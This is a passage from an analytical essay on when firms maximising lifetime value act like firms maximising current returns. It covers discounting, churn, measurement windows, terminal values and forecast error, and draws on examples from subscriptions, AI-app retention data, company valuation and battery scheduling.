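*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) examines who responds to reminders, using an experiment with more than 53,000 students in New York. Some of the students received texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37 to 43 per cent. Athey and colleagues estimated that reminding only the half of students with the largest predicted effects would have achieved 68 per cent of that gain, compared with 50 per cent for a random half. Targeting the students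 least likely to apply, who seemed to need the reminder most, did very poorly.

The best rule sent reminders first to students with a middling chance of applying. It was based on a simple model in which a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same amount. If the odds rise by half, a 50 per cent chance becomes 60 per cent, but a 5 per cent chance becomes only about 7 per cent and a 95 per cent chance about 97 per cent. This rule achieved around 75 per cent of the full gain with half the messages. Unlike some of the retention offers, the reminders didn't seem to put anyone off, so a bad rule could at worst waste them.

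### When predictions are good enough

In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) agree that the goal is to find customers whose behaviour an action will change, but argue that a firm can often find them without estimating the change. To decide whether to show someone an advert, the firm needs to know only whether the effect exceeds the cost. If likely buyers are also the easiest to persuade, ranking people by how likely they are to buy will select roughly the right ones. A firm can also usually predict purchases more precisely than it can estimate effects.

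They tested this on data from the advertising company Criteo, which had shown an advert to a random 85 per cent of nearly 14 million users. One model estimated the effect of the advert on each user. The other was trained on users who had never seen the advert, and predicted only how likely each user was to buy without it. On users held back for testing, the second model did at least as well as the first at every level of spending.

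They also cite a telecommunications firm that used a churn model to choose whom to contact. In an A/B test, this raised the top-up rate among likely leavers by more than 50 per cent. So targeting customers by their risk of leaving can beat doing nothing, even if targeting them by the effect of contact would have done better.

This is a serious argument for using predictions when experiments are expensive. But it depends on whether the people with the highest scores are also the most responsive. That seems to have been true of Criteo's likely buyers, but not of the customers in Ascarza's experiments who were most likely to leave. The firm can't tell from predictions alone which case it is in. It has to try the action on some customers and withhold it from others, though checking a ranking this way takes far less data than estimating an effect for every customer.

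### What the firm has to estimate

The same change in retention is worth more on a larger account, so a firm that ranks customers by that change alone can contact the wrong ones. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* therefore ranks customers by an offer's effect on both churn and later cash flows, minus the cost of the offer. In two field experiments, campaigns based on this ranking were significantly more profitable than those based on competing models.

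In the notation of the Bellman equation, the firm needs the difference between Q(s, a) and Q(s, b) for the same customer. It can estimate this directly with an experiment that assigns this month's action at random, treats everyone as usual afterwards, and compares the discounted flows from the two groups. The comparison estimates the effect of a one-month departure from the baseline, which is what a round of policy improvement requires.

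A ranking by predicted lifetime value compares V across customers. It shows which customer it would be worse for the firm to lose, but it doesn't compare two actions towards the same customer.

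## How do discounting and customer loss bring the two together?

In the running example, the firm declines to push the paid extra because it would gain $5 this month and lose $8.32 of expected later margin. That loss is smaller if the firm gives later months less weight, or if the subscriber is likely to leave soon whatever the firm does. If it is below $5, a manager paid on lifetime value makes the offer too.

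### Heavier discounting

Setting γ to 0 removes every term of the value function after the first. V is then the current reward, Q(s, a) equals r(s, a), and the stock objective becomes the current-flow objective.

For a γ above 0, it helps to know how much of the total comes early. A constant flow of r per period that never ends is worth r/(1 − γ). Everything after the first H periods is the same endless flow delayed by H periods, so it is worth γᴴ times as much. The first H periods therefore carry a share of the value equal to

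1 − γᴴ

With a monthly discount factor γ of 0.99, the first year accounts for 11 per cent of the total discounted weight. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 100 months, which account for 63 per cent. With γ at 0.9, the effective horizon is ten months and the first year accounts for 72 per cent.

The subscriber in the example is worth 10/(1 − 0.95γ), and the offer costs the firm 0.05γ times that amount. The cost equals the $5 gain when γ is 1/1.05, or about 0.952. Below that, the firm should make the offer even if it is maximising lifetime value.

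A γ of 0.952 a month means an interest rate of 5 per cent a month, which compounds to about 80 per cent a year. Marketing Dictionary's examples use 10 and 15 per cent a year. At 15 per cent the offer still costs $8.10, and at 30 per cent it costs $6.93. A firm that will go bankrupt without cash this month might be impatient enough to make the offer, but no ordinary cost of capital (the return investors require) is close to 80 per cent a year.

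### The point where more patience changes nothing

| γ per month | Subscriber's worth if the firm never makes the offer | Worth if it makes the offer every month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | $15.00 |
| 0.90 | $68.97 | $78.95 |
| 0.952 | $105.00 | $105.00 |
| 0.97 | $127.39 | $118.11 |
| 0.99 | $168.07 | $137.61 |

The best policy changes only once as γ rises, at γ = 0.952. Raising γ from 0.97 to 0.99 increases the subscriber's value by about a third but does not change the best policy.

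Every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a point. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call it the Blackwell discount factor and credit the theorem to Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023). A policy that is best for every γ from there up to 1 is called Blackwell optimal, after the statistician David Blackwell. The point exists because there are finitely many policies, and the value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, like 10/(1 − 0.95γ). Two such curves either coincide or cross a finite number of times, so there is a last crossing before γ reaches 1, and the ranking stays fixed after it.

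A firm therefore only has to know which side of the last crossing it is on, not its exact discount rate. In the example, a firm below that crossing is myopic because there are only two policies to choose from. With more states or actions, the best policy may change several times as γ rises, and a firm with an intermediate γ, though below the last crossing, may give up some current margin for the future but less than a more patient firm would.

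If actions can't affect the next state, the two objectives agree at every discount factor γ. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system whose recommendations today don't affect the results of later ones, though their main interest is in deliberately lowering γ when data are scarce.

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) reports a similarly abrupt change in an experiment with two planning programs. In each task, the programs could give up some reward to get information before committing to an answer. The first program valued information only for the reward it would lead to, while the second also got a bonus for reducing its uncertainty. In the Diagnosis task, for example, a program had to name one of four conditions, for a reward of 10 if it was right and −50 if it was wrong. It could run noisy tests first, each of which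 reduced its total reward by 1. The table gives the second program's success rate minus the first's, in percentage points, over 500 attempts each.

| Task | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger (one way to get information) | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Diagnosis (two tests) | −1.6 | +1.0 | +7.0 | +7.8 |
| Bandit (four things to inspect) | −4.8 | −3.0 | +22.0 | +16.2 |

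At 0.95, both programs ran about six tests in Diagnosis. At 0.99, the first program still ran about six, but the second ran almost ten. Chance could easily explain the gaps at 0.90 and 0.95, but not the gaps of 7 and 22 points.

Both programs count future rewards, so comparing them is only an analogy for stock and flow objectives. The paper's explanation, that a low γ cuts the effective horizon below the number of observations the program needs, is also doubtful. A γ of 0.95 gives an effective horizon of 20 steps, and the second program never averaged more than ten observations. More likely, two actions had nearly equal scores and the change in γ reversed their order, as it does at 0.952 in the subscriber example. The main text calls performance "robust" across these values of γ, which is hard to reconcile with the table, though the description fits rewards better than success rates. In Diagnosis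 at 0.99, the extra tests reduced the total reward by about as much as the extra correct answers increased it.

### Retention as a second discount factor

The geometric formula multiplies a payment due n months from now by (γρ)ⁿ, so retention reduces the weight of later payments in the same way as γ. With γ at 0.99 and retention at 95 per cent, the subscriber has the same value as one who never leaves but whose payments the firm discounts at 0.9405. To find the share of value in the first H months, replace γ with γρ:

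| Monthly retention | Combined factor γρ | Effective horizon | Share of value in the first six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99 | 100 months | 6% |
| 95% | 0.9405 | 17 months | 31% |
| 75% | 0.7425 | 4 months | 83% |

Almost all of this shortening comes from customers leaving, and very little from interest.

Now keep the offer as it is, bringing in $5 and lowering this month's retention by five percentage points, but let the subscriber's usual retention be ρ. The offer costs 0.05γ × 10/(1 − γρ), which is less than $5 whenever

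γ < 1/(ρ + 0.1)

With γ at 0.99, this holds when retention is below about 91 per cent. At 90 per cent or less, the right-hand side is at least 1, so even the most patient firm should make the offer.

A firm with 91 per cent monthly retention loses about two-thirds of its subscribers in a year. That is bad but not unusual, whereas an 80 per cent cost of capital is extremely rare. So when the two objectives agree on an offer like this one, customer loss is much more likely to be the cause than discounting.

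Retention and discounting enter the formula in the same way, so a firm can easily count customer loss twice. Suppose an analyst raises the discount rate to allow for the risk that subscribers leave, using a γ of 0.9405, and then also multiplies γ by the 95 per cent retention rate. The subscriber seems to be worth $93.87 instead of $168.07. The offer then seems to cost $4.41, so the firm makes it when it should not.

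### Harm that grows with churn

The 91 per cent threshold assumes that the offer lowers retention by five percentage points however loyal the subscriber is. If the extra customer loss has causes unrelated to the offer, such as job changes or moves abroad, the offer instead drives away one in nineteen of those who would otherwise have stayed (5 out of 95). The threshold is then almost the same, at 91.4 per cent.

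But perhaps the offer doubles whatever churn there already was. The results are then very different:

| Usual retention | Subscriber's worth | Cost of the offer if it takes off 5 points | Cost if it doubles churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | $335.57 | $16.61 | $6.64 |
| 95% | $168.07 | $8.32 | $8.32 |
| 85% | $63.09 | $3.12 | $9.37 |
| 75% | $38.83 | $1.92 | $9.61 |

In the last column, a less loyal subscriber is worth less, but the offer is also more likely to drive her away. These effects roughly cancel, so the cost of the offer stays close to one month's margin. The objectives then disagree even at 75 per cent retention, and agree only above about 99 per cent. High churn therefore justifies maximising current returns only if the firm also knows that its actions add little to the churn.

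### Retention figures for AI assistants

Figures for AI assistants in 2026 fall on both sides of the threshold, depending on what they measure. According to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a data brief on mobile apps, churn in February was 25 per cent for ChatGPT and about 36 per cent for both Claude and Grok. The brief doesn't define churn, but Blacker (2026) calls it 30-day churn in an earlier Apptopia brief, also titled *Gen AI Chatbots*. If the February figures use the same measure, ChatGPT's monthly retention was 75 per cent, far below the threshold of 91 per cent.

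These figures seem to describe people who use the apps, most of whom don't pay. Sensor Tower, a rival data company, explicitly bases its churn rate on active users. By its definition, an app with 100 active users in February, of whom 80 return in March, has a churn rate of 20 per cent (Hoey, 2023, *Retain More Active Users with Sensor Tower's Churn Analysis*). Forbes Hrvatska's *Nije ChatGPT* reports Sensor Tower's retention figures for May 2026 as 86 per cent for ChatGPT and 73.7 per cent for Claude, but doesn't make clear whether they cover all users or only new ones. Either way, a company loses no subscription margin when a free user stops opening its app, so none of these figures can be used for ρ in the example.

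Data on paying customers fit better. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* uses e-mailed receipts from American consumers who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4 per cent of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still subscribers, as were 72.5 per cent of those who had also paid for Claude. These figures imply monthly retention of about 96 and 95 per cent. YipitData warns that it may miss some cancellations, which would make retention look too high, but the monthly rate would fall under the threshold only if true six-month retention were below 57 per cent. If ChatGPT's subscribers reacted to a hard sell as the one in the example does, the two objectives would still lead to different choices.

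Older or less popular products look different. Earnest Analytics' *AI Series Part 3*, an undated study of credit card records, found that ChatGPT kept 74 per cent of its paying customers after three quarters, but that most other AI tools kept between 20 and 40 per cent. That works out at 84 to 90 per cent a month for the other tools, just under the threshold. Among AI-powered apps of every kind, 6.1 per cent of people on monthly plans were still paying after a year, compared with 9.5 per cent for other apps, according to figures from the subscription-software company RevenueCat reported by PPC Land. A constant rate of 79 per cent a month would produce the 6.1 per cent figure, but the real rate isn't constant. According to Subscription Insider, the biggest difference between RevenueCat's stronger and weaker AI apps appeared at the first renewal. An app might therefore be right to make the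 offer to a subscriber in her first month but not to one who has already renewed several times.

In the subscriber example, a customer who leaves is gone for good. Sensor Tower has a separate category for "resurrected" users, who were once active, lapsed and came back. Suppose a former subscriber returns with probability q each month. Losing her then costs the firm the difference between the value of a subscriber and the value of a former subscriber, which comes to

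m/(1 − γ(ρ − q))

Returning customers therefore shorten the horizon in the same way as departing ones, because both make a customer's status today a weaker predictor of their status next year. With retention at 95 per cent, a return rate of only 4 per cent a month is enough to make the offer acceptable. Earnest Analytics reports that some of ChatGPT's lost customers come back, but not how many return each month.

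### Retention that the firm causes

All of these calculations take retention, ρ, as given, but it depends partly on how the firm treats its customers. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's uninstalls in the United States rose to about 200 per cent above their average in one week of March 2026, after OpenAI made an agreement with the Department of War. An analyst who put that month's retention into the formula would have concluded that ChatGPT's users were fickle and that the company had little to lose by displeasing them.

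An analyst can make the same mistake with the subscriber. A firm that has always made the offer sees 90 per cent retention in its records. If the analyst takes this as the subscriber's usual rate, combines it with the ordinary $10 margin and assumes that the offer takes off five more points, the subscriber seems to be worth $91.74 and the offer seems to cost $4.54. The offer looks harmless because it has already lowered retention, so the firm keeps making it.

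Testing only on its remaining customers can also mislead a firm. If its product has already driven away the people it annoys most, a further annoyance may appear to do little damage, because those who are left can put up with it. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that as Grok's daily users in the United States fell by 28 per cent from April, frequent users became a larger share of those who remained, which suggests that casual users were leaving. Frequent users tend to be more loyal. In Blacker's figures, Claude's churn was 20 per cent among the heaviest tenth of users and 46 per cent among all users.

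A firm can get stuck even if its arithmetic is correct. Suppose each of two teams can make its own offer every month. Each offer brings in $8 and drives away one in nineteen of the subscribers who would otherwise have stayed.

| Offers made every month | Monthly margin | Retention | Subscriber's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $10 | 95% | $168.07 |
| One | $18 | 90% | $165.14 |
| Both | $26 | 85% | $166.78 |

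If both teams are already making their offers, neither should stop alone, since that would lower the subscriber's worth from $166.78 to $165.14. Each team can test its own offer and correctly report that dropping it would lose money, yet the firm would do best to drop both. Keeping both loses less than 1 per cent here, but the firm won't find that loss by testing one offer at a time, because each offer shortens the time the subscriber is likely to stay and so leaves less future income for the other offer to put at risk.

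## How does a short measurement window bring the two together?

A firm can also shorten its horizon by measuring results over a short period. If it judges the paid extra by this quarter's margin, it leaves out most of the $8.32 that the offer costs, because most of that cost comes after the quarter ends. A manager paid on that margin will make the offer, even if the firm discounts future returns very little and its subscribers are loyal.

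### Truncation and discounting

A measurement window gives payments inside it the same weight as in lifetime value and later payments no weight, whereas discounting reduces the weight of later payments gradually.

Return to γ = 0.99 and suppose the firm can make the offer only this month. The offer reduces expected margin in every later month. A window of W months, counting the current one, includes W − 1 of those months, and the cost inside it is

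8.32 × (1 − 0.9405^(W−1))

| Window, counting this month | Cost of the offer inside the window | Apparent profit from the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $0 | $5.00 |
| 3 months | $0.96 | $4.04 |
| 12 months | $4.08 | $0.92 |
| 15 months | $4.79 | $0.21 |
| 16 months | $5.00 | just below zero |
| 24 months | $6.29 | −$1.29 |
| No limit | $8.32 | −$3.32 |

With a window of 15 months or fewer the offer looks profitable, and from 16 months it doesn't. (If the firm didn't discount inside the window at all, the change would come one month sooner.)

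Discounting is equivalent to using a measurement window that ends at a random time. If there is a 1 per cent chance each month that counting stops for good, a payment due n months from now has a 0.99ⁿ chance of being counted, which is its weight under γ = 0.99. A manager in that position cannot prepare for a final month, as she could with a fixed window, because she does not know when payments will stop counting towards her score.

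### As the end approaches

Suppose the offer is available every month and the manager's score covers a fixed period. V_k is the most that a current subscriber can add to the score with k months left, so V₀ is zero. The offer brings in $5 and costs 0.99 × 0.05 × V_(k−1), so the manager makes it whenever V_(k−1) is below about $101.

Working backwards from the end gives V₁₁ = $98.95 and V₁₂ = $103.16. The manager therefore leaves subscribers alone while 13 or more months remain, and makes the offer in each of the last 12. She waits three months longer to start than she would with a one-off offer, because the chance to make more offers later raises the value a subscriber can add before the window closes.

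An annual bonus never has more than 12 months left to run, so under it the manager makes the offer in every month of the year. For 1,000 subscribers, in today's money, the results are:

| | No offers | Offer every month |
|---|---|---|
| Margin during the bonus year | $87,600 | $103,200 |
| Subscribers left at the end | 540 | 282 |
| Later margin from them, with no further offers | $80,500 | $42,100 |

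The manager's score rises by $15,600, but the firm loses $38,400 in later margin. When the next bonus year starts, she has about half as many subscribers as she could have had, faces the same 12-month window, and makes the same choice. A two-year window would protect subscribers for the first year only.

### Rolling windows

The firm could instead move the end of the window forward by a month every month, so that the manager always looks 24 months ahead. Her plan would still include offers in its last 12 months, but she would carry out only its first step before planning again. She would therefore never reach those last 12 months or make the offer.

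This works only if the window is long enough. With a rolling window of 12 months, V₁₁ is below $101 every time she plans, so she makes the offer every month indefinitely. Rolling the window forward removes the rush at the end, but she still gives no weight to anything that happens after the window. The depletion she plans for the final months can also distort her current decisions. A training course that is worthwhile only if the subscriber stays looks less worthwhile in a plan that drives the subscriber away in the second year.

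Companies often report a trailing total instead, such as margin over the past 12 months. If a manager's score is the discounted sum of all future monthly reports, every dollar appears in 12 of them whenever it arrives, so the score ranks her actions as lifetime value does. This assumes that she stays in the job. If she expects to leave in a year, her score again covers a fixed window.

### How much a window can leave out

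Suppose no month's reward can exceed Rmax in size. A window of H months leaves out the rewards from month H onwards, whose discounted total is at most

γᴴRmax + γᴴ⁺¹Rmax + γᴴ⁺²Rmax + … = γᴴRmax/(1 − γ)

If rewards are never negative, the omitted part can change the comparison between two policies by at most this amount. A policy that is ahead by more than that inside the window is therefore better overall. (If rewards can be negative, the lead has to be twice as large.)

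For the subscriber, Rmax is $15. With γ at 0.99 and a 12-month window, the bound on the value left out is about $1,330, which is useless for someone worth $168. The bound is this high because it covers the case of a subscriber who never leaves. Her retention rate is at most 95 per cent, so we can replace γ with 0.9405 (0.99 × 0.95), which lowers the bound to $121. If the firm never makes the offer, the window actually leaves out $80.50. To guarantee leaving out less than $1, the firm would need a window of 728 months using the first bound, or 91 months using the second.

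### Adding a terminal value

Firms rarely want to forecast margins for 91 months, let alone 728. They can keep a short window if they add a terminal value, an estimate of everything that comes after it. In symbols, the firm chooses the plan with the highest

E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_(H−1) + γᴴU(s_H)]

where s_H is the state when the window closes and U is the firm's estimate of what each state is worth.

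If U equals V, the best attainable value, a window of any length gives the right choice. The Bellman equation defines V(s) as the largest attainable E[r₀ + γV(s₁)]. Expanding V(s₁) the same way gives the largest attainable E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V(s₂)], and continuing to H steps gives the expression above. So a plan that maximises that expression begins with a best action. With H = 1, the firm counts only this month's margin and the value of the next state, which is how it decided against the offer.

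Suppose U can be wrong by up to ε in any state, and the firm makes a new plan every month. For any plan, using U instead of V changes the score by at most γᴴε, because the estimate is used only at the end. The score of the action the firm picks may therefore be too high by up to γᴴε, and the score of the best action too low by up to the same amount. So the firm's choice falls short of the best one by at most 2γᴴε, provided it acts perfectly afterwards.

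It may not, since it will plan with the same faulty estimate next month and could lose up to 2γᴴε again. Discounting these losses and adding them up gives

2γᴴε + γ × 2γᴴε + γ² × 2γᴴε + … = 2γᴴε/(1 − γ)

The firm can shrink the bound by lengthening the window or improving the estimate, but improving the estimate often shrinks it more. With γ at 0.99, halving ε shrinks the bound as much as adding 69 months to the window.

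In practice the firm may do far better than this worst case. The table shows how high the terminal value of a current subscriber must be to stop the manager from making the offer, assuming a former subscriber's terminal value is zero.

| Months counted explicitly | Terminal value must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | $101.01 |
| 3 | $91.51 |
| 6 | $72.43 |
| 12 | $7.33 |
| 13 or more | $0 |

A firm that has always made the offer would estimate $137.61 from its records. This is about $30 too low, but the firm would still choose correctly with any of these windows. With a 12-month window, even a terminal value of $10 is enough to lead to the right choice.

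### Learning with a guessed value

*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to programs that learn by trial and error. A long horizon makes learning slow, because the program has to work out which of its many past actions led to a later reward. The method shortens the horizon and compensates with a guess, h, of each state's value.

The method blends the guess into every step instead of cutting off the future at a date. It lowers the discount factor from γ to λγ, where λ is between 0 and 1, and adds the guess, weighted as (1 − λ)γE[h(s′)], to the reward. The program then values the next state at λ times its own estimate plus 1 − λ times the guess. With λ at 1, the problem is unchanged. With λ at 0, the program counts only the next reward and uses the guess for everything after it. The method raises λ during training, so a poor guess matters less over time.

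Setting λ = 0.5 for the subscriber cuts the effective horizon from 100 months to about two. If the guess is zero, the program simply discounts later returns more heavily. It estimates the offer's cost at $0.67 and makes the offer. If the guess is the $137.61 from the firm's old records, the program estimates the cost at $6.90 and correctly declines.

According to the paper, the value of a policy the firm has followed makes a good guess. It never exceeds what the program could achieve in the modified problem, which limits how much it can mislead the program.

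The researchers tested the method on five simulated robot-control tasks, with 30 runs on each. The program learned faster with the guess than without it, though on one task the gain was minor and on another the program may have settled on a worse solution. Lowering the discount factor with a guess of zero did not improve on a program that had started by imitating the stored data. Potential shaping, which uses the guess but keeps the long horizon, did worse than the original reward. So the benefit seems to require both a shorter horizon and a useful guess. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because the researchers tuned its λ schedule separately for each task after tuning the standard program.

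### Terminal values in company valuation

An analyst valuing a company usually forecasts a few years and uses a terminal value for the years after that. One method forecasts free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus cash invested. Another starts from book value and adds residual income. Over an unlimited horizon, the two methods give the same answer whatever the book values are. Accounting researchers have argued over whether one works better when the forecast stops after five years.

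Lundholm and O'Keefe (2001), in *Reconciling Value Estimates from the Discounted Cash Flow Model and the Residual Income Model*, argue that it is misguided to ask which model is better, because both give identical values for every company in every year when properly applied. They attribute the different values researchers get to inconsistent assumptions, and even small inconsistencies can cause surprisingly large differences.

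In an invented example, a company has no debt and a book value of $100 million, and each year it earns 12 per cent of its opening book value. Investors require a 10 per cent return. Book value grows by 8 per cent in the first year and 4 per cent a year after that. Free cash flow is earnings minus the growth in book value, so it is 12 − 8 = $4 million in year 1 and 12.96 − 4.32 = $8.64 million in year 2. It more than doubles because slower growth requires less reinvestment. Residual income rises from $2 million to $2.16 million.

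The analyst forecasts year 1 explicitly and assumes steady growth of 4 per cent from year 2. To calculate the terminal value consistently, the analyst must work out year 2's figure from the slower growth in book value. Adding 4 per cent to year 1's figure is easier but inconsistent.

| Basis of the terminal value | Cash-flow method | Residual-income method |
|---|---|---|
| A proper forecast of year 2 | $134.5 million | $134.5 million |
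| Year 1's figure plus 4 per cent | $66.7 million | $133.3 million |

As Lundholm and O'Keefe argue, the methods disagree only because of the shortcut. But the shortcut halves the value under one method and barely changes it under the other, which matters to an analyst who can't be sure the forecast is right.

Penman and Sougiannis (1998), in *A Comparison of Dividend, Cash Flow, and Earnings Approaches to Equity Valuation*, tested valuation methods based on dividends, cash flows and accounting earnings over horizons of various lengths, with and without terminal values. For forecasts, they used the average payoffs that companies later produced, and they compared the resulting valuations with market prices. Methods based on accounting earnings had smaller errors than those based on cash flows or dividends. Market prices are estimates too, so the test shows which method comes closest to what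 investors paid.

In *On Comparing Cash Flow and Accrual Accounting Models*, a reply to the critique, Penman (2001) accepts that a complete and consistent forecast must give one value, but objects that analysts don't have such a forecast. He imagines a savings account that holds $100, earns the required 10 per cent and pays nothing out for five years. A five-year forecast of its cash flows is a row of zeros, and no growth rate applied to zero will produce $100. The current balance gives the right value immediately. An analyst could make the cash-flow method work by adding a terminal value of $161.05, the balance after five years, but that figure is a book value.

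Penman finds the same pattern at Home Depot, an American chain of hardware shops. Its operating income rose from $941 million in 1997 to $2,565 million in 2001, while its free cash flow was negative every year and reached −$861 million. The company was investing heavily, and investment counts as a loss in free cash flow until the returns arrive.

Penman's later paper *Valuation Models* connects this to terminal values. Valuing a company by residual income up to some date is equivalent to discounting its dividends up to that date and using its book value then as the terminal value. The remaining error is the gap between the company's value and its book value at that date, which is the ε in the bound above. Book value is a poor guide when accountants leave out something valuable. Penman's 2001 reply notes that accounting-based methods do relatively poorly where the accounts are close to a record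 of cash, as they are for research and development.

Heinrichs, Hess and colleagues (2011), in *Extended Dividend, Cash Flow and Residual Income Valuation Models*, tested the consistent approach on more than 1,700 companies. They forecast full sets of accounts and corrected for gains and losses that bypass earnings, and all the methods then gave identical values. The average bias of the cash-flow method fell by 48 percentage points with forecasts from a statistical model and by 23 with analysts' forecasts. This is good evidence for Lundholm and O'Keefe's diagnosis. Parienté (2003), in *Revisiting Ohlson's Equity Valuation Model*, also concludes that there is no basis for claiming that residual income works better over a finite horizon.

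The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Changing the method adds no information to a complete forecast, but an analyst with only five years of figures has to estimate the terminal value, and an imperfect stock on the balance sheet is often a better basis for that than a flow multiplied by a guessed growth rate. Guessing the growth rate hasn't become any easier. Ohlson and Rueangsuwan (2026) argue in *Formal Equity Valuation* that analysts generally can't meaningfully tie a company's own growth rate to its financial figures, so formulas that depend on one are hard to use.

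### How far ahead to plan for a battery

A company that trades electricity with a battery buys when the price is low and sells when it is high. The stored energy is a stock (in the counting sense), and the trading revenue is a flow. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues, 2026) examined how far ahead such a company should plan by simulating six types of battery over two weeks of hourly prices, some modelled on Estonian markets. Every three hours, the program received a new forecast, planned the most profitable schedule for a window of up to 36 hours, and carried out only the first three hours of it.

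With perfect foresight, revenue rose as the window lengthened and then levelled off. Batteries that charge fully in an hour gained little from windows longer than 5 to 8 hours, while those that need four hours benefited from windows of 16 to 24 hours. A fast battery can empty and refill before tomorrow's price peak, so the peak doesn't affect what it should do now, but preparation has to start much earlier for a slow one.

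When forecasts were wrong, a longer window could reduce revenue. The table gives the best window for one set of prices modelled on the day-ahead market, where companies trade electricity for the next day.

| Time to charge | Almost perfect forecasts | Errors typical of the day-ahead market | Errors ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| 4 hours | 26 hours | 19 hours | 5 hours |
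| 8 hours | 28 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours |

The exact window length matters little, because revenue was often nearly the same across a wide range of windows. When forecast errors were about as large as those in day-ahead forecasts, planning too far ahead usually reduced revenue only slightly, but in one case where prices varied less, it cut a four-hour battery's revenue by 30 per cent.

The program assigned no value to energy left in the battery when the window closed, so every plan sold whatever it profitably could before then. The program usually replanned before reaching that point, like the manager with the rolling window. Still, some of the benefit of a longer window probably came from moving the final sell-off further from the steps the program carried out. Assigning a value to leftover charge might provide that benefit with a shorter window and less reliance on distant forecasts.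 De-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues leave a related idea, learned targets for the final charge, to future work.

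## How do forecasting errors bring the two together?

When its price forecasts were poor, the battery company earned more by not planning too far ahead. Forecasts of customer value also contain errors. A firm cannot observe a subscriber's lifetime value in advance, so when it tries to maximise that value, it maximises a model's estimate. Some errors in the model lead the firm to make the same choices it would make if it were maximising current returns, and others lead it to make worse ones.

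### How wrong the estimates have to be

The paid extra brings in $5 now and costs $8.32 in later margin. To work out that cost, the firm has to estimate both the 5-point fall in retention and the subscriber's value of $168.07. If it values her correctly but estimates the fall at less than 3.0 points, it makes the offer. It also makes the offer if it estimates the fall correctly but values her at less than $101, which would happen if it thought her usual retention was 91 per cent instead of 95.

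Smaller errors are enough if they go in the same direction. Estimates of 3.8 points and $130 are each about a quarter too low, and together they give a cost of $4.89.

Suppose the firm tests the offer on 200 subscribers and leaves another 200 alone. Its estimate of the fall in retention will typically be off by about 2.6 percentage points. This error would lead it to wrongly make the offer about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 subscribers in each group, it would make this mistake about one time in twenty.

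A firm that ignores effects that aren't statistically significant will do worse. With 200 subscribers in each group, a true fall of 5 points passes the usual 5 per cent threshold only about half the time. The rest of the time, the firm treats the fall as zero and counts only this month's $5. The British bank's model had no term for the bank's own actions, so a bank that used it to compare actions would make this error every time.

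Chance can also cause the opposite mistake. A gentler sales pitch that lowers retention by only 2 points costs $3.33, so the firm should use it under either objective. But with 200 subscribers in each group, the firm would overestimate the harm enough to reject the pitch about 30 per cent of the time, while a manager who looked only at this month's margin would always make the right decision.

### Forecasts built from recent purchases

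A grocer doesn't find out when a shopper has left for good, so it has to infer this from her purchases. A popular model for this is the BG/NBD (beta-geometric/negative binomial distribution), which Fader, Hardie and Lee (2003) introduced in *“Counting Your Customers” the Easy Way*. For each shopper, it uses how many repeat purchases she has made (x), when she made the last one (t), and how long the grocer has been observing her (T).

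The model assumes that an active customer buys at random moments, at an average rate of λ a month. After each purchase she leaves for good with probability p. Suppose she has bought nothing since time t. She may have left after her last purchase, which has probability p and makes the silence certain. Or she may have stayed, which has probability 1 − p, and happened not to buy for T − t months, which has probability e^(−λ(T−t)). The chance that she is still a customer is therefore

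(1 − p)e^(−λ(T−t)) / [p + (1 − p)e^(−λ(T−t))]

If she is still a customer, her expected number of purchases in the next n months under the model is (1 − e^(−λpn))/p. The firm doesn't know λ or p for any one person, so it uses four parameters to estimate how they vary across all its customers and combines this estimate with her own x, t and T.

To see how the forecast behaves, take λ and p as known, with p at 5 per cent.

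| Usual rate of buying | Time since last purchase | Chance she is still a customer | Expected purchases in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a month | None | 95% | 8.6 |
| Once a month | 2 months | 72% | 6.5 |
| Once a month | 5 months | 11% | 1.0 |
| Once every 4 months | 5 months | 84% | 2.4 |

These forecasts are sensible if the grocer leaves its shoppers alone. But suppose it sends the shopper in the third row a coupon so generous that she comes in once. Her forecast jumps from 1.0 purchases to 8.6, even if the coupon didn't change her habits. In the model's data, a purchase after a long gap was strong evidence that the shopper was still a customer, but a purchase prompted by such a coupon is much weaker evidence.

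The grocer can influence only two of the three inputs, the number of purchases and the date of the last one. A manager who wants to maximise the total forecast on 31 December therefore has to get people to buy shortly before that date, which is also what a manager paid on December's sales would do. If the shopper then stays away, the forecast falls, but slowly. Three months after the coupon it is still 4.4 purchases, whereas without the coupon it would have been close to zero.

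The BG/NBD model is widely used. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, reports applying it to more than 500 million of those businesses' past customers. Shopify chose the model partly because shop owners can easily understand its three inputs.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Fader and colleagues tested the BG/NBD on 81 simulated markets of 4,000 households each. They fitted it to one year of purchases and forecast the next year's sales. The average error was 2.7 per cent and the worst was 7.0 per cent, with larger errors where people rarely bought. An older and very similar model had generated the purchases, so the test mainly shows that the BG/NBD is a good substitute for that model. The errors are also for total sales, where mistakes about individual customers largely cancel.

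Forecasts for individual customers are harder. In 2008 Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim compared the older model with the rules that managers already used, such as treating a customer as lost after a set number of months without a purchase. At an airline, the managers' rule correctly predicted for 77 per cent of customers whether they would buy again, while the model was right for 74 per cent. At a clothing retailer the figures were 83 and 75 per cent. The model did better only at predicting total purchases across all customers.

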